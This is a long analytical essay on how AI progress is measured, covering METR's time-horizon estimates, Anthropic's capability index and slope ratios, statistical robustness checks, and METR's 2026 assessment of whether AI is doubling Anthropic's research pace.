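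Almost all of that fall came from the five RE-Bench tasks in METR's suite, which test research engineering. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent of its attempts at four of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100, 100, 86 and 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The tasks reward optimising a program, which Opus 4.6 also does well in other tests.

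The higher scores therefore probably reflect a real skill. If contamination were the main worry, using only the private tasks would give a cleaner estimate, but it would leave out some of the tasks most relevant to automated AI research. Either way, a few tasks accounted for almost five hours of the estimate.

Anthropic ran similar tests on its slope ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It described the ratio as relatively stable but published no figures from these tests. It said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable choice could emphasise or hide the strengths of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledged that this is itself a selection. A company is likely to track the skills it is trying to improve, so its index may rise faster than its models' overall abilities.

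Removing benchmarks from an index cannot show how models would do on work that none of the benchmarks cover. Infobae reports METR's warning that Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR estimated a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the acceleration in the index, but thought the true acceleration on well-defined tasks could be from 1.3 to 3. The wider range is better to quote for capability, even though METR reached it partly by judgement.

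Adding data can change an estimate as much as removing it. In February 2026, a forecaster tried to predict METR's horizons for Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex before METR published them. He added newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, estimated each model's capability, and converted those estimates into horizons using eight models METR had already measured. Opus 4.6 came out far ahead, mainly because of its high score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

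Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many of the same benchmarks. When the forecaster included them, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, rose. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model's benchmark scores had changed. So few models had scores on both of these newer benchmarks that adding one more changed their estimated difficulty.

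An analyst can also vary which models count towards the trend. Epoch AI prepared each of its capability measures in four ways: only record-setting models, all the main numbered releases from three companies, the best score available on each day, and daily scores interpolated between records. Interpolation corrects for the fact that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four versions, so they don't depend on its rule for selecting models. But all four versions use the same benchmarks, so they don't test whether the conclusions depend on benchmark selection.

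### Changing the curve

A few failures on very short tasks can make METR's logistic curve too shallow. To measure the effect, METR changed every result for Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task had some chance of failure. Others used curves with different shapes, gave less weight to surprising failures, or averaged the results of tasks with similar lengths. For Opus 4.6, the horizons from the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Compared with METR's standard method, these alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%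 and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

To compare these methods, METR tested how well each predicted results it was not fitted to. For each AI model, it left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, predicted the model's success on the missing family, and repeated this for every family. It left out whole families because tasks within a family can be so similar that the results on some would reveal the results on the others.

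The best predictions came from a logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models. METR tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, and predictions kept improving as it pulled harder, until all the slopes were the same. AI models may differ in how quickly their success falls with task length, but a slope estimated from one model's results is so noisy that fitting separate slopes makes predictions worse. The faulty penalty had also pulled slopes together, but towards zero instead of the average.

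With a shared slope, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 8.4 hours (calculated from METR's other figures) instead of 12. The shared slope's predictive accuracy is a good reason to prefer the lower number, though several other methods predicted nearly as well. The test of predictive accuracy also cannot show which curve is best for tasks longer than any in the suite.

The shape of growth over time is even harder to determine. An independent reanalysis of METR's data up to December 2025 fitted four growth paths to the models' abilities. One was a straight line, one levelled off, and two could bend upwards. All four fitted the existing data about equally well, with a mean squared error of 0.067 between the predicted probabilities and the actual results, but their forecasts differed greatly. Adding METR's results for older models did not show which path was right. A straight reference trend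 is therefore reasonably safe for judging models released within a few months, but the data give little reason to trust it several years ahead.

The reanalysis also showed that the 80% horizon is ambiguous, because it can refer to an AI model's success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length or to its average success rate on all tasks of that length. The first rate is higher because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. An increase of one standard deviation in this difficulty had the same effect as making a task 4.7 times as long.

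Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 1. It succeeds 83% of the time on a one-hour task of average difficulty. If half of all one-hour tasks are as hard as 12-minute tasks and the other half are as hard as 5-hour tasks, it succeeds on 96% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 73% overall. The 50% horizon is 5 hours both for tasks of average difficulty and for tasks picked at random, but the 80% horizon is 75 minutes for the former and only 36 minutes for the latter.

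For one of the strongest models in the data, the reanalysis gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and about 5 minutes on randomly chosen ones. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Someone who wants to delegate work needs the figure for randomly chosen tasks, but 5 minutes is probably too low, because the reanalysis treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. This makes tasks look more varied than they are.

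### Allowing for error in the inputs

METR's published intervals don't account for errors in the task lengths. METR estimated how much these errors matter using SIMEX, a method that adds noise and then extrapolates back to zero noise.

SIMEX reduced the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes. On METR's exponential relationship, adding as much noise again would multiply the horizon by 1/0.64 on average, an increase of 56 percent. Among the simulated datasets, the effect ranged from no change to an increase of 150 percent. Extrapolating back from these extremes gives reductions of 0 and 60 percent, the range METR says it cannot rule out.

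METR applied the correction to several curves for Opus 4.6. In this table, the uncorrected figures for the last three curves are calculated from the percentage changes that METR published:

| Curve | Uncorrected 50% horizon | Corrected | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model | 12.0 hours | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| The same, with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
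| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 hours | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The corrected figures agree much more closely than the uncorrected ones, so much of the disagreement between the curves seems to come from their different sensitivity to noise. This is somewhat reassuring, but all four corrections rely on the same noise assumptions. METR also tried the correction on a method that does not fit a fixed curve. With added noise, the success rate sometimes never fell to 50%, so there was no 50% horizon to correct.

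METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave its estimates inside the published intervals. Even the lowest figure in the table, 5 hours 20 minutes, is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6, which starts at 5 hours. But most of the changes lower the estimate, and an interval that allows for the random choice of tasks doesn't account for a method that tends to give answers that are too high. If the correct analysis gave 5 hours 20 minutes, the interval would move down too. Scaled by the same proportion, it would run from about 2 to 29 hours instead of 5 to 66.

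Input errors also carry over when someone uses capability estimates in a further analysis. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied how fast AI services became cheaper between January 2025 and July 2026. The average listed price hardly changed, but the models on sale became much more capable. To estimate the price of a fixed level of capability, Zhu fitted the equation

log(price) = α + βθ + δ_t + error

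where θ is a model's estimated capability, β is how strongly price rises with capability, and δ_t is the effect of month t. The month effects show how prices change at constant capability.

Random errors in θ make β too small. Some models with high estimates are really less capable than they appear, and some with low estimates are more capable, so prices seem to depend less on capability than they do. The quality improvement then seems less valuable, and the estimated fall in prices is too slow. Zhu compared three ways of treating this error. The capability scale relies on ten benchmarks to link older and newer models. Six of them worked differently for models from different years, possibly because some models had trained on them, so Zhu also repeated the analysis without those six:

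| Treatment of error in capability | Annual fall in price, all ten linking benchmarks | Annual fall, without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's plausible range | 40% | 29% |
| Estimates adjusted towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| Estimates treated as exact | 59% | 32% |

Zhu drew 20 sets of random values for capability, calculated the index for each set and combined the results, so the final interval includes the uncertainty about capability. But the draws ignored prices, which further weakened the apparent link between price and capability. The typical β was only 0.61 times as large as when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact. This method can therefore produce a biased estimate even though its interval accounts for uncertainty about capability.

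The adjusted estimates come from multiplying each model's distance from the average for its group by

λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ² is the variance of true capability within the group and s is the standard error of the model's estimate. With Zhu's τ² of 0.275, a model with a standard error of 0.135 keeps 94 percent of its distance from the average. A model with a standard error of 1 keeps only 22 percent. The method relies on its own assumptions about the errors, and Zhu does not claim to know which of the three treatments is right.

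Removing the suspect benchmarks left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but reduced the estimated fall in prices from 59 to 32 percent a year when estimates were treated as exact. With random draws, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Two scales can rank models in almost the same order but place them at different distances from each other. Trend slopes and slope ratios also depend on those distances, so the ECI's high correlation with a simple ranking of models is little evidence that its slopes are reliable.

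When capability is the outcome and release date is the predictor, random errors in capability scores make the trend line's slope less certain but don't flatten it. They do flatten the slope when capability is the predictor, as when Ho and colleagues predicted time horizons from capability scores.

The estimated size of these errors also depends on the statistical model. Zhu found the smallest standard errors for the most capable AI models, because people test them on more benchmarks, but Anthropic reported large uncertainty for Mythos Preview because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. Part of this difference may come from Zhu's equation, which applies the inverse logistic function to scores and then assumes equally large errors at every level. It gives a score of 97 percent as much weight as a score of 50 percent, although a few faulty questions can distort the higher score far more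 once it is transformed.

### Using only the data available at the time

All of these tests use today's data. To find out how often a method raises a false alarm when a new model appears, an analyst has to repeat the estimate for earlier dates, using only the data that existed on each date. Anthropic did this in a *walk-forward test*, refitting its whole index for each of the company's past release dates to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was new.

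Anthropic gives no figures from this test either, though they would help show how unusual Mythos Preview's lead is. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line through eight earlier frontier models. If several of those models had also seemed 5 points above trend when they came out, its lead would be unremarkable. Even the largest lead of the nine would not be very strong evidence by itself, because chance alone would give the newest model the largest lead one time in nine, so the size of the earlier leads matters as well as their order.

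Economists have studied this problem in more detail. The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and its trend or potential output, and central banks have to estimate it before they know how the trend will develop. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, collected the American output figures that were available in each quarter from 1965 to 1997. They applied eight methods of estimating the trend to each vintage and compared the results with estimates based on the figures available in 2000. To find out why estimates changed, they calculated up to four versions of the gap for each quarter:

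| Version | Output figures | Quarters used |
|---|---|---|
| Real-Time | As published at the time | Up to that quarter |
| Quasi-Real | As published in 2000 | Up to that quarter |
| Quasi-Final | As published in 2000 | All quarters to set the model's parameters, but only those up to that quarter to estimate the gap |
| Final | As published in 2000 | All quarters |

The difference between Real-Time and Quasi-Real comes entirely from revised output figures. The difference between Quasi-Real and Quasi-Final comes from new parameter values, and the difference between Quasi-Final and Final comes from knowing what happened in later periods.

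The revisions were about as large as the output gap itself. The correlation between the Real-Time and Final estimates ranged from 0.49 to 0.89, depending on the method. The errors also persisted, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.96 between revisions in neighbouring quarters. At a correlation of 0.9, about two-thirds of an error would remain after a year, so waiting a few more quarters would not have helped much. Official estimates by US Federal Reserve staff had similar problems in the 1980s and early 1990s.

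The revisions came mainly from the trend at the end of the series, where there were no later data to show whether a change would last, and less from corrected output figures. A straight line fitted to eight evenly spaced capability scores, each with a typical error of 2 points, shows part of the reason. The line's standard error is 0.7 points in the middle and 1.3 at the last score, or 1.7 at the last score if the analyst lets the line bend. The trend is least certain at the latest point, which is usually the one people are most interested in.

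Two of the eight methods also used inflation, which should contain information about the output gap, but they were no more reliable than the others. Adding an indicator means estimating more parameters, which may offset its benefit. A break in a trend can also take years to recognise. American growth slowed after 1973, but Orphanides and van Norden judged that economists could not reasonably have included the change in their trend before 1977.

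Later studies found similar problems in the euro area. *The Reliability of Real Time Estimates of the Euro Area Output Gap* used estimates from 1999 to 2006 and found that even the sign of the gap was very uncertain, mostly because the models' parameters kept changing. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* reports that measures of uncertainty could be unreliable too.

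There may also be no final answer to check against. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* finds that estimates of the American output gap can change a great deal even after many years. Earlier research had found that the Federal Reserve's real-time estimates had become much more reliable since the mid-1990s, but most of that improvement disappeared when the comparison used a later vintage, which included revisions made after the global financial crisis.

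AI capability estimates have a much shorter history, but they have already been revised. *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that METR's estimated rate of progress rose a lot when it replaced some of its tasks in January 2026, although the AI models had not changed. The correction in March then lowered the horizons of the newest models. Anthropic's estimate of the slope of its earlier trend fell from 15.7 to 13.6 points a year between two system cards.

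The public ECI is harder to follow across editions because its scale can move too. Epoch AI keeps Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so if new results show that GPT-5 is stronger than it seemed, its score stays the same and other models' scores tend to fall. Epoch AI has reported a recent pace of about 15 points a year in one analysis and 14 in another. The difference need not be a revision, since one period starts in April 2024 and the other in September. Refitting the current data up to each old date would not fully reproduce the earlier editions, because the refit would use corrected scores and the newer Bayesian method. A complete record requires saving each edition when it is published.

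A change in how researchers collect data can also look like a real change in what they measure. In the first version of the price study, Zhu reported that prices fell 52 percent a year, based on data up to August 2026. The August prices came from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived copies. But for the typical model with prices for both July and August, the price had not changed. In the revised version, Zhu ended the series in July, which reduced the estimated decline to 40 percent a year. Zhu decided to do so after seeing the August result, against a rule set beforehand, but disclosed that and published both results.

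### What a report should publish

Readers cannot judge a claim about AI progress from a central estimate and an interval alone. A report should also include:

1. the date of the estimate and a saved copy of the scores, list of models and code behind it,
2. an explanation of which errors the interval covers and which it leaves out,
3. the result of every reasonable alternative the researchers tried, including those that weaken the conclusion,
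4. the analyses they planned in advance, and any they added or changed after seeing the data, and
5. for a revised estimate, the old and new figures, with the effects of corrected data, new models and new methods shown separately.

For each alternative, the researchers should recompute the gap or slope ratio as well as the newest model's score. Removing a benchmark may lower a new model's score by 3 points but lower the baseline by 2, so the gap shrinks by only 1. In other cases the score hardly changes but the baseline does, which changes the gap.

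Confidential data make this harder but still possible. Anthropic could publish the slope ratio from each of its tests, under labels such as "without coding benchmarks", and how far above the trend each earlier model was when it was new. Neither would reveal the benchmarks or their scores. Anthropic could also give an outside evaluator a saved copy of every edition of the index, so that the evaluator could check whether a change in the ratio came from new models or from revised scores for old ones.

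## Deciding whether the level is elevated, and why

When a new model scores above the trend, an assessor has to find out whether the gap is real, what caused it, and whether it calls for action. Showing that the gap is real, or what caused it, does not settle whether to act. On 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. The same day, it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

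### How much an alarm should change our minds

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI progress has sped up, and runs a test that detects 90 percent of real accelerations. In the simulations by Ho and colleagues, the slope-ratio test also gave a false alarm in 38 percent of the cases without any acceleration. If this test gives an alarm, the probability of a real acceleration is

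P(real | alarm) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 0.18 / 0.484 = 37%

In 1,000 such tests, progress would have sped up in 200, and 180 of those would produce an alarm. The 800 tests without an acceleration would produce another 304 alarms. Most alarms would be false, even though the test misses few real accelerations.

With these error rates, the lack of an alarm is more informative than an alarm, since it lowers the probability of an acceleration from 20 percent to 4 percent. But the test can detect 90 percent of accelerations only once it has enough data from after the change. If it catches only half of them in the first few weeks, the lack of an alarm in that period lowers the probability only to 17 percent.

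The result also depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. The same alarm raises a 5 percent probability to 11 percent and a 50 percent probability to 70 percent. In Anthropic's case, there were good reasons to start with a low probability. METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of its report. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, so some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast for progress to accelerate. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

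A second alarm with the same error rates would raise the probability from 37 to 58 percent, but only if its errors were independent of the first alarm's errors. Refitting the same benchmark scores with another curve would not provide that independence. Data on how efficiently a company trains its models would come closer to doing so.

### Setting the trigger by the cost of mistakes

A probability of 37 percent may be enough to justify action, depending on the cost of being wrong. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, M the cost of missing a real acceleration, and p the probability that the acceleration is real. If action would prevent the whole cost of a miss, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. It is better to act when

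p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger is a 10 percent probability that the level is elevated, and an analyst who has reached 37 percent should act. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the trigger is 50 percent and the analyst should wait for more evidence.

One alarm can therefore justify a response that does little harm if unnecessary, but not one that does a lot. Suppose a miss does 90 units of harm, unnecessary monitoring does 10, and an unnecessary pause in development does 90. At a probability of 37 percent, only the monitoring is worthwhile. If monitoring prevented only a third of the harm from a miss, it would prevent 30 units instead of 90, and the probability needed to justify it would rise to 10/(10 + 30), or 25 percent, which is still below 37.

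Nobody can precisely quantify the harm from losing control of AI research, but a company could at least state roughly how many false alarms it would tolerate to avoid one missed detection. Without such a statement, it can always respond to an uncomfortable estimate by asking for more certainty.

### Ruling AI out and ruling it in

If AI doubled the pace of research and nothing else changed, capability would rise faster. An analyst who sees no acceleration can therefore rule out such a doubling, provided that the test would have detected the acceleration and that progress would not have slowed without AI.

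Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is doing the research, because progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of its four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method can cause such an acceleration even if people do all the research behind it, and so can more chips or more staff.

To attribute the acceleration to AI, an analyst needs evidence about how it happened. Researchers may be able to say which advances depended on AI. Timing can help, since AI assistance has to come before the progress it explains. The analyst can also check whether other inputs grew faster than before, and by enough to explain the acceleration.

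### Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos Preview jump

In April 2026, Anthropic's slope ratios for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, but the company held that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. It supported this with four kinds of evidence.

The most direct evidence came from interviews. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped them much. This is the right kind of evidence for a question about causes, but outsiders couldn't check it because Anthropic kept the advances secret. Interviews could also miss a diffuse effect. If AI made everyone's routine programming and debugging 30 percent faster, researchers might still credit every important idea to a person, even though the ideas would have come later without AI.

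Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were smaller than they had first seemed. It also judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff. Both findings are evidence against autonomous AI research, but they are much weaker evidence against AI speeding up research as an assistant, which METR later found was the source of most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

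The fourth argument was that the fourfold productivity gain in the staff survey was too small to double the overall pace of progress.

The last three kinds of evidence concern what Mythos Preview could do, which mainly affects later models. Only the interviews addressed whether earlier models had caused the jump.

### From productivity to progress

Greenblatt doubts that the fourfold figure means what it appears to mean. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he asks what question the staff answered and how long they spent on it. If Anthropic considers the survey low-effort or uninformative, he would like it to say so or leave such surveys out of future system cards. He also wants precise estimates from the company and its senior researchers.

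The wording matters because people can count saved time in different ways. Suppose an engineer uses AI to finish two things in one day: a task that would have taken a day by hand, and a set of three extra analyses that would have taken another three days. If nobody would have done the extra analyses without AI, they may be worth little, and the engineer's contribution may have risen by far less than a factor of 4.

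The conversion from productivity to progress is equally uncertain. Anthropic's April figures imply that a productivity multiplier has to reach about 40 to double the pace. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Greenblatt that gives researchers' work a much larger effect:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If research labour quadruples while R&D compute (the computing power that researchers use for experiments) stays fixed, software progress, meaning improvement from better methods, becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If software accounts for half of all progress and the other half comes from training runs that keep growing as before, overall progress becomes about 1.6 times as fast.

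By October, informal polls on Slack had produced an average productivity estimate of about 12 from staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. The two conversions give these results:

| Reported productivity multiplier | Overall pace implied by Anthropic's April figures | Overall pace implied by Greenblatt's equation, if software is half of progress |
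|---|---|---|
| 4 (Mythos Preview) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 (Mythos 5) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 12 (internal model, October) | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview holds in both columns, but the safety margin is smaller in the right-hand column, where a productivity multiplier of 7.4, rather than 40, is enough to double the pace. Doubling would then be only one or two model generations away from the April survey.

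These numbers are only as reliable as the polls they come from. Infobae reports that METR treated the Slack answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR had said of an earlier survey that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but the counts are not much easier to interpret. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR used the figure to argue for a substantial uplift among Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree.

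The argument is that faster programming alone could not produce so much code. Suppose programming used to take half of an engineer's time, and each piece of code still requires as much planning and checking as before. Then even instant programming could at most double the engineer's output. An eightfold increase means either that AI has also sped up the planning and checking, or that much of the new code gets less of both. The first implies a large productivity gain, while the second could imply a small one.

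### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better evidence than this. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

Zvi quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, code output, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models. METR also saw internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. Anthropic held back some information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback throughout. Their help probably made the assessment better informed,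 but METR did not gather its evidence independently.

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. News reports have quoted several numbers from the assessment, which describe different things:

| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, relative to earlier growth, with a 95% interval |
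| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same estimate under alternative choices of method |
| 1.7 | The estimate in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, which left out the newest unreleased models |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate when it included models from all developers |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's judgement of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks |

The 95% interval assumes METR's preferred method. An alternative method can give a result as low as 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration. The range of 1.3 to 3, which METR reached partly by judgement, does not show the disagreement within its team. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the team was divided on some points, and uncutnews reports that most, but not all, of those who worked on the project came to believe in a rough doubling.

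The index may miss some of the progress that matters most for AI research. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a recent unreleased model, which METR calls Model 2, scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, about a month of progress. But Model 2 improved greatly on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Mythos Preview had scored 54.8 percent. He guesses that Anthropic did not train Model 2 in many general skills because it was only for internal use. METR similarly says it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because growth in the index has sometimes lagged behind growth in real-world effects.

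The figure of 1.4 for all developers could mean that 1.9 is too high. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case their scores would be the less reliable guide to real progress. A simpler possibility is that Anthropic really has sped up more than the rest of the industry.

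METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute could still have contributed to progress. If it continued to grow at the old rate, it would have kept improving the models at about the old pace, and something else would have to explain the acceleration.

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted METR's full report, which ran to about 100 pages. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing.

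Zvi reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. The redactions therefore give outsiders no good reason to raise or lower the estimate, but they make its credibility depend heavily on METR's judgement.

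### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's attribution of the acceleration to AI is less certain than its estimate of the pace. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed "perhaps 80 per cent" of the current acceleration to AI, and Bot Mutiny describes the figure as a guess. METR based the attribution partly on ruling out training compute as an explanation and partly on interviews and surveys, which it found consistent with a doubling caused by AI.

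An 80 percent share of the acceleration is a smaller share of total progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72. AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress, likewise puts the speed-up due to AI at 1.7. Treating the contributions as factors that multiply to 1.9 gives a similar answer, with 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, for AI and 1.9^0.2, or 1.14, for everything else.

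Both calculations measure AI's effect against a period when Anthropic's staff already used AI. If AI had made research 10 percent faster in that period, its total effect compared with a world without AI would be 1.1 × 1.67, or about 1.84.

The timing of the acceleration also makes its cause harder to determine. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. If AI now accounts for most of a roughly twofold acceleration, either the other causes have faded or the pace rose again after the initial change. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, but a single slope fitted to the whole period since October 2025 cannot show which explanation is right.

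Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half, because METR's estimate leaves out R&D compute. This compute is used to test ideas for models rather than to train them, so it could still be a cause even if training compute is ruled out. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas and write experiments faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to run those experiments.

Greenblatt's equation shows how this would change the attribution. Suppose AI made labour 1.67 times as productive and Anthropic increased its R&D compute by the same factor, beyond what it would otherwise have used. Progress would be 1.67 times as fast, but the extra labour alone would have made it only 1.67^0.55, or 1.33, times as fast. This division lowers labour's share of the total acceleration from 80 percent to 0.55 × 80, or 44 percent. Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this equation.

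Whether 44 or 80 percent is the better figure depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is responsible for both the extra labour and the extra compute. If it would have bought the compute anyway, AI is responsible only for the labour. Tadepalli's division is more useful for policy, because it shows that a limit on R&D compute could slow progress even if AI kept improving. But the argument that Anthropic had an incentive to buy this much compute is not evidence that it did.

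### Short horizons on real work

Ramez Naam also challenges the picture of rapid progress, objecting that AI systems have far shorter time horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google than index-based estimates suggest. Figures from OpenAI, whose agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours, support his claim about the level of the horizon. If a typical task takes 5.7 hours, that success rate corresponds on METR's logistic curve to a 50% horizon of about 2 hours with a slope of 0.58, or 3 hours with a slope of 1. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 11.3 hours.

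Part of this difference probably comes from the human reference, if OpenAI's task lengths reflect the working times of people who know its projects. Naam estimates that specialists can be up to ten times as fast as METR's baseliners, which would more than explain a fourfold to sixfold difference in horizons. The messiness of real tasks may also contribute.

The rate can still be faster even if the level is lower. Suppose a model's horizon rises from 3 to 12 hours on METR's tasks and from 30 minutes to 2 hours on real work. The horizon on real work is a sixth as long at both dates, but both horizons have doubled twice. If the horizon on real work had risen only from 1 hour to 2, it would have doubled once, and METR's tasks would have overstated the rate. To tell these cases apart, a company would have to give successive models the same real tasks and judge success by the same rules. OpenAI's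 October figure covers only one date, and METR's estimate of 1.9 is for a different company.

Low success rates do limit how AI could be speeding up research. An agent that fails on two-thirds of these tasks cannot run a research programme by itself, but it can still save time. Suppose a person spends half an hour writing instructions for a six-hour task and checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. The average time is 0.5 + 0.65 × 6, or 4.4 hours, so the person works about 1.4 times as fast. This fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training without people, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

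### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

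The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so the public wording made the result seem clear when it wasn't. METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold, and by November Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed it.

Anthropic did not say on the day of METR's report whether it agreed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others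 go faster.

If a total acceleration of about 2 is enough, METR's central estimate is very close to the threshold. Under Anthropic's stricter July test, with an 80% share for AI, the total pace would have to be 2.25 to 2.4 times the old one, depending on how one divides the acceleration between AI and other causes. That is above METR's central estimate but inside its 95% interval.

We can turn the interval into rough probabilities by assuming that the logarithm of the true ratio follows a bell curve, with a wider spread above 1.9 than below it. The chance that the total acceleration exceeds 2 is then about 40 percent. The chance that AI alone has doubled the pace is about 13 to 20 percent, if its share is exactly 80 percent. By the earlier formula, a company should respond to the first probability if a miss would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. For the second, a miss would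 have to be roughly four to seven times as bad.

Those ratios seem easy to reach when the response is modest, such as closer monitoring or another outside assessment, since the threshold exists to warn of a feedback loop that could be very hard to stop. They are harder to reach when the response is a long pause. METR's finding that the July models posed little catastrophic risk is a reason not to treat the threshold itself as an emergency, but it is little evidence about later models. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.
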